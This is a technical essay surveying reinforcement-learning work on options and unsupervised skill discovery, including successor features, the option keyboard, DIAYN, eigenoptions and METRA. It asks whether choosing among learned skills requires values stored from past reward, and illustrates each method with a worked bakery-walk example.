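Without using reward, an agent can also learn when to stop. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains each option to end in a predictable place. It measures predictability by the entropy of the option's final state, which is zero if the option always ends in the same state and grows as its endings become more varied. If the bakery walk ends at the shop door half the time and at the corner the other half, its entropy is one bit. Training lowers the entropy by making one of these endings more likely than the other.

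To do this, the agent learns an option model and trains the termination condition with it instead of a value function. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the objective as "completely independent of the task reward". The update does not use a comparison of values, so deleting or corrupting the critic would not affect it directly.

The stopping rule does not compare the values of options, but past reward still indirectly influences where they stop. Any single final state satisfies the objective equally well, and in the experiments options tended to end in states they already visited often. Which states an option visits depends on its policy, which Harutyunyan and colleagues still train on reward. If fish had always brought more reward than bread, the woman would have walked elsewhere, and her walks would probably have come to end elsewhere.

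Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, aim for variety instead. They train options so that someone who knew where an option started and ended could tell which option it was. Formally, they maximize the mutual information between the option and its final state, given its starting state:

information = H(end, given start) − H(end, given start and option)

H stands for entropy. The difference is large when the options as a group end in many different places but each one ends predictably.

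They tested the method in a four-rooms world with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant goal worth 2. In ten trials, their agent usually found the distant goal, while an actor-critic without options went to a nearby goal every time. Option-critic agents with ordinary reward-based stopping found the distant goal only occasionally. The new agent's chooser still picks the option with the highest stored value, after adding a bonus for options it has seldom used. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) also replaces reward in the termination objective, on the grounds that the usual rule favours the best current option until it dominates the whole task.

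These methods show that an agent can work without value comparisons in its stopping rule. But reward still trains the policies inside the options, and Kanagawa and Kaneko's agent also uses option values to choose among options.

### Options inside a language model

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies option-critic to mixture-of-experts language models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). They change experts at almost every token, which causes delays when the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's fast memory, because the machine must keep loading new ones.

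In this version, an option is a set of experts that the model may use until the option stops. The experiments used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers. Each layer has 32 experts, four of which are active for any token. A small controller added to each layer decides when to change the permitted set and which experts to include. The reward at each token measures how closely the modified model's prediction matches the original model's, and a deliberation cost discourages switching.

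With sets of 16 experts and η at 0.02, the controllers switched at about 4% of tokens, compared with 55% to 59% for the original model by the same measure. With sets of eight, the controllers switched at about 9% of tokens, compared with 75% to 79% for the original model. The accuracy scores below are for mathematics problems (MATH), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) and a multilingual version of MMLU (MMMLU).

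| Test | Original model | Sets of 16 experts | Sets of 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.5% | 64.0% | 27.5% |
| MMLU | 79.5% | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| MMMLU | 67.5% | 59.5% | 39.0% |

The model kept about nine tenths of its accuracy with sets of 16 and lost much more with sets of eight. A higher deliberation cost further reduced switching but lowered accuracy. With sets of 16 and η at 0.04, the model switched at 1.2% of tokens and scored 55.0% on MATH. Each test used 200 questions, so most scores have a margin of error of six or seven points, and Shen and Henderson trained each version only once.

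The controllers estimate option values during training but don't use them afterwards. One part of the network computes the stopping probability from the model's current internal state and the current set of experts, and another part scores the experts for the next set. The trained model therefore chooses among options using only what is stored in its weights, which makes it a large, practical example of stored value in the broad sense.

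### A planner as chooser

Bacon and colleagues leave open how an option-critic agent chooses among options. The possibilities they list include policy gradients, temporal-difference learning (the family of methods that includes Q-learning) and a planner that uses option models. Their four-rooms agent used Q-learning, but the two theorems don't require it. An agent that chose with a planner would need no cached value for any option, so the architecture is no evidence that choice among skills requires a stored value.

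Such a planner would still use options shaped by past reward, and options from option-critic did poorly in one planning comparison. Suppose the woman plans her morning after hearing that the fish has gone bad. An accurate model of her bakery walk predicts that the walk will probably end at the corner, because fish used to be worth more than bread. She can plan to choose the bakery walk again there, which adds a decision.

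## The view that a skill's worth can be computed when it is chosen

When the woman hears that the baker's flour is bad, she still knows the way to the bakery and how long the walk takes. Only the worth of arriving has changed. A cached value of 0.53 for the walk combines its length and the worth of the bread into one number, so she can't recover either from it.

An agent could instead store what each skill does and work out the skill's worth when it has to choose. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes two situations where this should help: an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, and a producer whose production line stays much the same while prices vary. In both, the skills remain useful while their worth changes, so an agent that keeps the skills separate from their worth has much less to relearn.

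### What an option model contains

The option model that Sutton and colleagues defined in 1999 has two parts. The reward part is the discounted reward the agent expects while the option runs:

R(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

Here *k* is the number of steps the option lasts, which may vary from run to run. The transition part covers where the option ends and how long it takes:

T(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ p(s′, k)

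where p(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in state *s′* after exactly *k* steps. Suppose the bakery walk ends at the shop after five steps with probability 0.8, and at the corner after three steps with probability 0.2. With γ at 0.9, T is 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or 0.47, for the shop and 0.2 × 0.9³, or 0.15, for the corner. These numbers don't add up to 1, because each combines how likely an ending is with how much its delay reduces its worth.

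To find the value of the option, the agent adds the reward part to the value of each possible ending, weighted by T:

Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + Σ T(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

If the walk itself brings no reward, and the shop is worth 0.90 and the corner 0.70, then the walk is worth about 0.53. When the woman hears about the flour, she can set the shop's value to 0 and use the same model to compute a new value of 0.10 for the walk, without having to walk anywhere.

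That calculation takes the values of the endings as given. An agent can compute them too, by a method called value iteration. It starts with a guess for every state, often 0, and then repeatedly replaces each guess with the value of the best option available there:

V(s) ← maxₒ [ R(s, o) + Σ T(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

A sweep is one pass through all the states. Sutton and colleagues note that the values converge to the highest values the agent can achieve with its options, regardless of the initial guesses.

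### Planning one room at a time

Sutton and colleagues first ran value iteration in their four-rooms grid world with the goal in a hallway. They set the value of the goal to 1 and every other value to 0. With single actions, each sweep extended the region of accurate values by one cell, so most states were still at 0 after two sweeps. With the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every state in the rooms next to the goal, and the second gave them to all the other states. Later sweeps changed the values slightly, but the agent already had a complete and optimal policy.

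These sweeps also took less computation, because each state had only two hallway options with two likely endings each, compared with four single actions with four possible results each.

When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single actions as well as hallway options. For two sweeps, it spread values outwards from the goal one cell at a time. Once the values reached a hallway, the hallway options spread them from room to room. By the fourth sweep, the planner had closely approximated the value of every state, while single actions alone would have reached only the states within three steps of the goal.

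The planner used the same option models for both goals. The experimenters had supplied the models in advance, as if there were no goal, and moving around the grid brought no reward, so the reward part of every model was 0. The only value the planner used was the 1 at the current goal, so it could choose among options without a record of past reward. This doesn't refute the claim about learned skills, however, because the experimenters wrote the options by hand instead of having the agent learn them.

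If an option's model is correct, the agent will achieve the value it planned for, but that value may be lower than what single actions could achieve. More options don't always make planning faster. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which extra options could slow value iteration when the initial value estimates were too high. They add that large problems have too many states for even one full sweep.

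### Planning with and without option models

Having options and having models of them are separate advantages. To compare the two, Botvinick and Weinstein tested three planners in the four-rooms task. Each planner simulated trips from the start to the goal and improved its plan as it went. The first had only single actions. The second also had options for reaching the doorways, but had to simulate every step of them. The third had option models, so it could go straight to a doorway without simulating the steps in between.

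Averaged over 100 runs, the doorway options greatly reduced the number of imagined actions, even without option models, because they directed the search towards useful places. Option models reduced the number further. Botvinick and Weinstein report that option models could make the difference between success and failure when each imagined step carried a 0.1 chance that the planner would lose its place, which ended the trial. At that rate, a planner gets through twenty imagined steps about 12% of the time, but through four jumps with option models about 66% of the time.

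They also point out that an option model can be accurate where a detailed model isn't available. A chess player may have a good idea of her chances against an opponent without being able to predict his moves. Klissarov and colleagues add that a planner using option models needs fewer predictions to look equally far ahead, so fewer errors accumulate.

### Where past reward can enter a planner

An objection to this view is that the reward part of an option model is itself a stored summary of past reward. This did not matter in the four rooms because the reward part was always 0, but it can be nonzero in other tasks.

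Suppose the woman has an option that takes her to the bakery, where she buys a roll and eats it on the spot. Eating is the sixth action and brings a reward of 1, so the reward part of the model is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. She then hears that the flour is bad. If she plans with this model, she still computes a value of 0.59 and sets off. She fails the revaluation test just as an agent with cached values would, even though she plans with a model.

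She would pass the test if the option ended at the shop door, eating were a separate action, and she had lowered the reward she expects from eating. So the result depends on where her options end. Longer options make planning easier, but they are more likely to include the reward that later changes.

The values of the states where options end can also come from past reward, if the planner searches only partway and relies on cached values for the rest. To see whether a planner has to rely on stored judgments, it helps to go through what it needs:

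- It must keep the transition part of each option model, which contains no reward.
- It needs the reward part only if reward can arrive while an option runs. Even then, it can store how often each kind of event happens along the way and apply the current rewards when it chooses.
- It needs the values of the end states while it plans, but it can compute them from scratch and discard them afterwards. It has to keep learned values only if its search stops before the plan is complete.
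- It must know what outcomes are worth now. It may have learned this from past rewards, or someone may have told it.

If the woman knows from experience that bread is good, her choice to walk to the bakery depends on past reward in the broad sense. But her liking for bread is a judgment of an outcome, not of the walk, and she could have learned about the bread from a neighbour without ever making the trip.

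### Successor features

Storing events and applying rewards to them later is the idea behind successor features. Barreto and colleagues assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

The features φ describe what happens on that step, such as whether the woman eats bread. The weights *w* give what each feature is worth at present. The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then keeps to that policy:

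ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

In this formula the subscripts count steps, and each φ is the whole list of features for that step. Since the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose the woman has one policy for getting and eating bread and another for fish. The bakery lies five sunny steps away and the fishmonger three shady ones, and in each case she eats on the action after she arrives. Her successor features at the front door are:

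| Policy | Bread | Fish | Sunny steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.59 | 0 | 4.10 |
| Fishmonger | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

If bread is worth 1, fish 0.6 and sunshine nothing, the bakery policy is worth 0.59 and the fishmonger policy 0.44. When she hears about the flour, she changes the weight for bread to 0, which makes the bakery policy worth nothing, so she chooses the fishmonger policy. If she then starts to value sunshine at 0.15 a step, the bakery policy is worth 0.61, all of it from the sunny walk, and she would choose it again.

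The agent can learn ψ with the same methods it would use to learn values, because each feature is treated as a reward. It still stores long-run predictions from experience, so it doesn't have to search step by step. Unlike cached values, these predictions don't fix what the predicted events are worth. The same approach can replace the reward part of an option model. Barreto and colleagues note that the universal option model, which Yao and others proposed in 2014, closely resembles their approach.

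How quickly the agent adapts depends on how it gets the new weights. If someone tells it the weights, it can immediately compute a new value for every policy. Otherwise it has to estimate them from rewards, but it can do so anywhere. Eating a slice of bad bread at a friend's house is enough to lower the value of every policy that leads to bread. Likewise, a rat that stored successor features could press a lever for pellets less often after the pellets made it ill in another cage.

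### Choosing among several policies

An agent with several policies could value each of them under the new weights and follow the best one. Generalized policy improvement does better by comparing them again at every step. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its policies:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is the value of taking action *a* and then following policy *i*. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if these values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the set, from every state. The reason is that the agent can always continue with the policy that looked best a moment ago, and it departs from that policy only for something that looks at least as good. The new policy is strictly better than all the old ones if no single old policy is best everywhere.

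If the stored value predictions may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, errors as small as 0.01 could weaken it by as much as 0.2.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the theorem doesn't require successor features. Any way of evaluating the old policies under the new reward would work. But Barreto and colleagues ask why an agent without successor features should work out the values of several old, perhaps mediocre policies when it could use the same effort to train a new one. Successor features avoid this problem by reducing each evaluation to a multiplication.

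A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε)

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size the feature list can have and *d* is the distance between the current weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved. The bound is loose, however. With γ at 0.9, φₘₐₓ at 1, *d* at 0.1 and no errors, it allows a shortfall of 2. If the weights have length 1, the highest value any policy could have is 10. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, measure the distance between tasks by the largest difference between their rewards instead.

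Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a continuous version of the four-rooms environment. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. The objects belonged to three classes, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps to a random value between −1 and 1. Across 250 such tasks, agents with successor features collected on average more than twice as much reward as a method that reuses old policies, which collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

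The agents estimated the new weights from the rewards they received and went on learning a new policy for each task, so this was not a revaluation test. One version of the agent also learned its features from the first 20 tasks. It seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because its features were active in more situations and so gave it more to learn from. But because those features came from past rewards, they can bring stored judgments about what could matter back into the method.

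In another experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 target positions. The agent trained on four of them, and its performance on the other eight also improved, although it had no policies trained for them. The experimenters had given it the distance to each of the 12 targets as features, so it could already represent the tasks it hadn't trained on.

### The option keyboard

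Fixed weights describe many wants poorly. For example, bread is worth less to someone who has already eaten three rolls. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights change as the agent acts, and uses them to combine skills.

The method starts with a few pseudo-rewards, each of which defines a basic option. If one pseudo-reward encourages walking and another encourages grasping, their sum defines an option for doing both, and walking minus grasping defines an option for walking without picking anything up. Richard Sutton compared such a scheme to a piano, where the basic options are keys and the combinations are chords.

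To play a chord, the agent needs the value of each basic option under each pseudo-reward, or *d*² value functions for *d* pseudo-rewards. It multiplies these values by the chord's weights and applies generalized policy improvement, which gives it a new option without further learning. This option may take actions that none of the basic options would take in the same state, so it isn't always equivalent to switching between them.

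The agent decides when to stop an option in the same way. It has an extra action that ends the option and earns its own pseudo-reward, and it takes this action when the pseudo-reward is higher than the value of continuing. The agent recomputes both for each chord, so the stopping rule depends on the current weights. In option-critic, the agent instead stops with probabilities learned from past rewards.

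Barreto and colleagues first tried the keyboard in a foraging task on a 12-by-12 grid. Food contained one or both of two nutrients, and the agent's stock of each fell by 0.05 every step. Whether a nutrient was good or bad depended on how much of it the agent already had. The keyboard used two basic options, one for each nutrient, and so needed four value functions. A chooser, called the player, picked from eight chords, each a different combination of seeking, avoiding or ignoring the two nutrients.

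They compared this agent with one that had only the two basic options and with ordinary Q-learning on single moves. In one scenario, both nutrients became harmful above a certain level. The agent with only the basic options did very badly because it could only collect more food. Adding any one chord with a negative weight improved its results considerably. Across the six scenarios, the agent with eight chords generally did about as well as the best alternative, using the same keyboard throughout.

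The advantage should grow with the number of nutrients. An agent that can seek, avoid or ignore each of ten nutrients has 59,049 possible combinations of preferences, but the keyboard would need only 100 value functions to cover them.

In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target that moved each time the robot got there. The keyboard had three basic options, which lasted eight steps each and moved the robot in directions 120° apart. Combining these options into chords let the robot head in any direction. Learning to control the joints directly was difficult because the robot rarely reached the target by chance. The basic options made learning clearly faster, and chords improved performance further. Agents with more directions to choose from took longer to learn but did better in the end.

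These experiments only partly support the view that an agent can compute a skill's worth when choosing it. The keyboard computes how to carry out a chord, but something still has to pick the chord. In the foraging task, this was a player trained with Q-learning, which stored a value for each chord and looked it up when choosing. If the agent's needs changed, these stored values would be out of date, even though the skills would still be useful.

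The player also lets the keyboard handle rewards that are not weighted sums of features. Without it, the agent would have to play a single chord with weights equal to the current reward weights, as in the 2016 method. An agent therefore doesn't need to learn which chord to play if the reward is a weighted sum of its features. Otherwise, it needs either a player that has learned from reward or a planner that can work out a sequence of chords.

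### What the features and policies leave out

Suppose the woman enjoys bread only with butter. If she weights bread and butter separately, each seems worth having alone. Barreto and colleagues point out that their method can't represent this strict "and" by combining pseudo-rewards. A feature for having both would solve the problem, but only if she had it when she learned her predictions.

In principle some set of features can express any reward exactly, because the reward itself can be one of them. But a feature that equals Monday's reward is of little use on Tuesday if the reward has changed. The features have to cover what might matter later, and someone or something has to choose them in advance. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) notes that they often represent things the agent cares about. Features that an engineer chose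 don't count as stored value, but features that the agent learned from earlier rewards, as in the four-rooms experiment, do. (Forward-backward representations learn what to predict without reward.)

The policies also limit this approach. If the woman stops caring about sunshine, she can set its weight to 0, but her bakery policy still takes the sunny side of the street. Generalized policy improvement will change her route only if one of her other policies makes a different step look better. The successor features also describe each policy in a particular environment, so if the council closes the street, her predictions will be wrong even though her weights are right.

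Past reward can therefore still determine which skills are available to evaluate. With reward-respecting subtasks, for example, the ordinary reward helps train each option from the start. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) states that earlier work on the option keyboard relied on basic options designed by people. The paper instead combines the keyboard with options that the agent discovers from its predictions of which states follow which.

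### How far the method scales

One way to cover every possible weighting of the features is to train a set of policies that includes an optimal one for each. The number of policies required often grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) look for a smaller set that a keyboard can combine to behave optimally for every weighting.

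Their algorithm starts with one policy, trained for an arbitrary weighting, such as equal weights. It then trains a player that receives the task's weights as an input and picks a chord in each state. Next it looks for weightings that the player can't solve optimally with the existing policies. If it finds any, it trains a new policy for one of them, discards policies that have become redundant, and repeats the process. When it finds no more such weightings, the agent can handle any weighting of the features without further learning.

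Alegre and colleagues prove that the resulting set is sufficient for all such tasks and also covers some rewards that are not weighted sums. In their experiments, the method outperformed others based on generalized policy improvement, and its lead grew with the number of features. This agent passes a revaluation test if someone gives it the new weights. But it learned both its policies and its player from reward on earlier tasks, so its flexibility comes from having already stored a great deal about what to do for each possible set of weights.

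*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the chosen features nor the trained player. Its agent has a set of policies learned beforehand and a model that predicts which states each policy will lead to. These predictions can be used to compute a policy's value. If the policy is imagined to halt at each step with probability 1 − γ, its value is the average reward in the state where it halts, divided by 1 − γ. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the average reward is 0.3, the value is 3.

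The model learns to generate such halting states without simulating the steps that lead to them. It contains no reward. When the agent receives a task, it samples halting states from the model and applies the task's reward to them. The reward can be any function of the state, not just a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

The agent evaluates a sequence of policies by sampling a state from the first policy's model, then a state that the second policy would reach from there, and so on. It weights the reward at each sampled state by the chance that the whole sequence halts during that policy. Suppose the woman starts on her route to the corner and, after each step, if she hasn't halted, has a 0.2 chance of switching to her route to the bakery. If γ is 0.9, the weights are 0.36 for the first route and 0.64 for the second. The weighted sum, divided by 1 − γ, is an unbiased estimate of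 the sequence's value, though a single sample may be far off.

Farebrother and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with several kinds of pre-trained policies. Planning over sequences consistently outperformed using the policies without planning, often by a large margin. On long tasks, its average relative improvement over planning with single actions was 200%. Relative improvements can look large when the baseline rarely succeeds, but the method also outperformed leading hierarchical methods, which train a chooser for the task.

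Accurate prediction over long periods remains difficult. Errors can build up because the model learns partly from its own predictions, and Farebrother and colleagues needed an additional training objective to keep its short-range and long-range predictions consistent. Their evidence comes from simulated environments in which the agent receives the full reward function. A robot that did not know what its owner wanted would first have to learn the reward, and the quality of its plans would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

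This agent comes much closer to a counterexample than the 1999 planner, because it chooses among learned skills and its chooser stores no record of the reward those skills produced in the past. The agent as a whole may still depend on past reward, since the planner can use policies pre-trained on rewarded tasks as well as policies pre-trained on data without reward labels.

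## The view that skills can be learned without any reward

Suppose the woman moves to a new town and spends her first week walking around, before she knows what any of the shops sell. By Sunday she can find her way to the square, the station and the river. None of these walks has brought her anything yet, but when she hears that there is a good bakery by the station, she already knows how to get there.

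In unsupervised skill discovery, an artificial agent first builds up a repertoire of skills by acting in an environment that gives no reward. It receives a task only afterwards. If this works, a planner like the one Farebrother and colleagues built could choose among skills that were learned without any task.

These methods still use pseudo-rewards, because reinforcement learning requires a number to maximize. The agent computes the pseudo-reward from its own movements, and the methods differ mainly in what the pseudo-reward measures.

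### Skills that an observer could tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, after the paper's title. It trains skills so that someone who saw only the agent's state could tell which skill was running. If S is the state, A the action and Z the skill, the agent maximizes

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

H is entropy and I is mutual information, as in Kanagawa and Kaneko's objective. DIAYN uses every state the skill visits, whereas their objective uses only the last. The first term is high when the state reveals the skill. The second is higher when the actions of all the skills taken together are more varied. The third subtracts the information the action gives about the skill once the state is known, because an observer can't see an action that changes nothing. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot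 arm is gripping a cup if the cup stays still.

By definition, I(S; Z) is H(Z) − H(Z | S), and I(A; Z | S) is H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z). When these are substituted, H(A | S) cancels, which leaves

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

The agent should therefore use all its skills equally often, visit states that identify the skill, and act as randomly as it can within each skill. The randomness makes the skills visit states that are farther apart, because a skill that acts randomly would otherwise often enter another skill's states.

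Computing H(Z | S) exactly would require a sum over all states and skills. DIAYN instead trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability q(z | s) that skill *z* is running when the agent is in state *s*. Using this estimate gives a lower bound on the objective, and the agent raises the bound by collecting the following pseudo-reward at every step:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

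Here p(z) is the probability of picking the skill. Suppose the woman is learning two walks and picks each half the time. At her front door the discriminator can't distinguish them, so q is 0.5 and the pseudo-reward is 0. A few steps along the walk she picked, q might be 0.8, which gives 0.47. When q reaches 1, she gets 0.69 per step, the maximum with two skills. If she wanders onto the other walk's street, where q for her own walk is 0.1, she gets −1.61.

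During training, the agent picks a skill at random for each episode and uses it throughout. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned how often to pick each skill. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested this, the agent picked its most distinguishable skills more and more often, and the others got little further training. The effective number of skills fell to about a tenth. So an agent can develop strong preferences among its skills even without a task.

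They then tested DIAYN on three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half cheetah" and a four-legged ant. They trained each body without reward, then scored its skills on the standard task of moving forward quickly. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for ordinary algorithms trained on the task itself. Others made it fall over at once and scored less than 100. The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and flop onto its nose. Most of the ant's skills moved it in arcs, and none scored more than 1,000, which is about what an ant gets by doing nothing.

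The hopper's result is less surprising given that a hopper can also score 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode, and DIAYN encourages it to stay upright. The episode ends when the hopper falls, and longer episodes bring more pseudo-reward because subtracting log p(z) keeps the pseudo-reward from being negative as long as the discriminator does better than chance. Without that term, the best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest dropping it in environments where a quick end is desirable. The designer's choice to include or drop this constant therefore determines whether the agent learns to prolong the episode.

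### Skills from the layout of the environment

Another approach derives skills from a map of which states lead to which. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the environment as a graph, in which each state is a node and two nodes are neighbours if a single action leads from one to the other. The graph Laplacian is the matrix

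L = D − A

where A has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. (Their experiments used a rescaled version.) An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers *e*, one for each state, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, neighbouring states have similar numbers, so the list varies gradually across the whole environment.

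Each eigenvector defines a pseudo-reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

An option trained on it, called an eigenoption, climbs towards the highest number and stops when no action would bring a further gain.

Suppose the woman's street has three places in a row: home, the corner and the bakery. One eigenvector is (−1, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 1. It gives her a pseudo-reward of 1 for each step towards the bakery, so the option takes her to the bakery and stops there. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and reversing it gives an option that takes her home. The eigenvector (−1, 2, −1), with eigenvalue 3, gives an option that takes her to the corner from either end. The remaining eigenvector, (1, 1, 1), gives no pseudo-reward for any move.

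Machado and colleagues tested eigenoptions in a version of the four-rooms world with reliable moves. The agent started in the bottom left corner and received a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. During training it chose at random among single actions and eigenoptions, while Q-learning learned values for the single actions from the results. They trained it for 500 episodes of 100 steps each and averaged the results over 100 trials. They also tested an open room and a maze, and in most of their comparisons the agent did better with eigenoptions than with single actions alone. It did best with 64 options, but adding only a few could make performance worse.

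A few long options can hurt random exploration because choosing one may undo dozens of single steps. Options that lead to doorways, for example, made a randomly exploring agent take longer to get from one state to another, because it kept crossing between rooms without reaching the corners. The same options help a planner, as in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues. The fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

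In this experiment the agent never used stored values to pick an eigenoption. The eigenoptions helped it find the reward, but the policy it learned used only single actions. The result supports learning skills without reward as a way to explore, and provides little evidence about how an agent should choose among those skills.

Machado and colleagues also built 1,024 options for the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. One option, built without using reward, scored 28 points, close to the best algorithms of the time. However, the researchers had examined all 1,024 options. An agent would have needed some way to find that one, most obviously by trying the options and comparing their scores.

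An agent that begins by moving at random may also never see the distant parts of its environment. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) addresses this with a cycle in which the agent learns eigenvectors from the transitions it has seen, builds options from them, and uses those options to explore further. The paper reports that agents using this cycle learned to collect reward faster, even counting the time spent discovering the options.

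### Skills that travel far

Skills can be easy to tell apart even if the agent hardly moves. Suppose one of the woman's skills is to stand a pace to the left of her door and another is to stand a pace to the right. If the discriminator can tell these positions apart, each skill earns DIAYN's maximum of 0.69 at every time step, as much as it would earn for walking to the station.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace this problem to mutual information, which takes no account of how far apart two states are. They measure distance by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to the other. Their agent learns a map φ that assigns each state a point in a space with few dimensions. Each skill is a direction *z* in that space, with the pseudo-reward

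r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

and the constraint that states one step apart can be at most 1 apart on the map. Without that constraint, the agent could increase its pseudo-reward just by stretching the map.

Over a whole episode the intermediate points cancel, so the total pseudo-reward is the distance between the first and last points in the direction *z*. If *z* has length 1, the woman can earn at most 5 for a walk that ends five steps from her door, and at most 1 for standing a step away, however long she stays. Because the map has few dimensions, training tends to use them for the directions in which the agent can travel furthest. With two dimensions, the ant's map came to match its position on the ground.

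The map can misrepresent trips that take more steps one way than the other. If the woman can jump down from a wall in one step but needs twenty to walk back up, the map has to put the top and bottom of the wall at most 1 apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it matters little in their test environments, where the agent can mostly reverse its moves.

The researchers compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks, repeating the main comparisons eight times. In two of the tasks, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to learn from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers measured how much ground the skills covered by sampling 48 skills and counting the one-by-one squares the robot entered. Only METRA learned to move these two robots in a variety of directions. Methods that rewarded novelty alone struggled even with the ant, whose joints can take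 an almost endless number of new positions while it stays in place.

Distance may not be what makes METRA work. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues that METRA's objective can be understood as a form of mutual information after all, and presents a method based on this interpretation that performs as well as METRA.

### Which rewards such skills can serve

A set of skills learned without reward is useful only if it suits the rewards that come later. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, examined how well skills that maximize mutual information between skill and state meet this condition.

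A policy can be described by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later time discounted. Its average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by the reward in that state. Mixing the shares of two policies gives shares that some policy can achieve, so the achievable shares form a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces. Because average reward is a weighted sum, at least one best policy for any reward function lies at a corner of this shape, and every corner is best for some reward function.

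In these terms, mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's shares and the average shares of all the skills. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To maximize this average, the agent must use only the policies with the greatest divergence, which always lie at corners. Every skill it learns is therefore optimal for some reward that depends on the state.

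But the agent usually misses many corners. All the skills in use must diverge equally from their average. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common divergence adds one more. Each skill fixes one of these, so there can be at most |S| different skills unless the corners happen to line up in a special way. There may be as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the limits are 100 skills and about 10⁶⁰ corners.

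A small example shows how the agent can miss a useful policy. Suppose the woman has three policies, and that every other policy's shares are a mixture of theirs:

| Policy | Bakery | Fishmonger | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bakery | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mostly fishmonger | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Some of each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If she uses the first two equally often, their average is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Each has a divergence of 0.31 from that average, while "some of each" has a divergence of only 0.04, so maximizing mutual information leaves it out. If she later finds that only the park is worth visiting, "some of each" would have given her an average reward of 0.2, while each of the two skills she kept gives 0.1.

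The proof concerns an agent that picks one skill and keeps to it. An agent that switches skills from state to state can sometimes behave in ways that no single skill would, although Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine warn that it may still fall short of the best policy. They also show that adding actions to the objective doesn't solve the problem.

Their main theorem is more favourable. It concerns an agent that starts from one way of behaving and adapts to a new reward. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses after adapting, plus the divergence between its new shares and its old ones. If an adversary chooses the worst possible reward, the starting point with the smallest loss is the average behaviour of the skills that maximize mutual information. On this account, a newcomer who knows many different walks is well prepared even if none of them is the one she needs.

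This result assumes the agent can adjust its shares directly. A real agent can only adjust its policy, and has to explore to find out how each adjustment changes the states it visits. The theorem explains why such training might help with later tasks, but not how much it would help a particular robot.

### A policy for every reward

A finite set of skills will always miss some rewards, so another approach learns a continuous range of policies and selects one when it receives the reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced forward-backward representations for this purpose.

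For any policy, let M(s, a, s′) be the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The value of that action is then the sum, over all states, of M multiplied by the reward there. The method learns two functions whose product gives M. In a simplified form that leaves out a weighting of the states, this is

M(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

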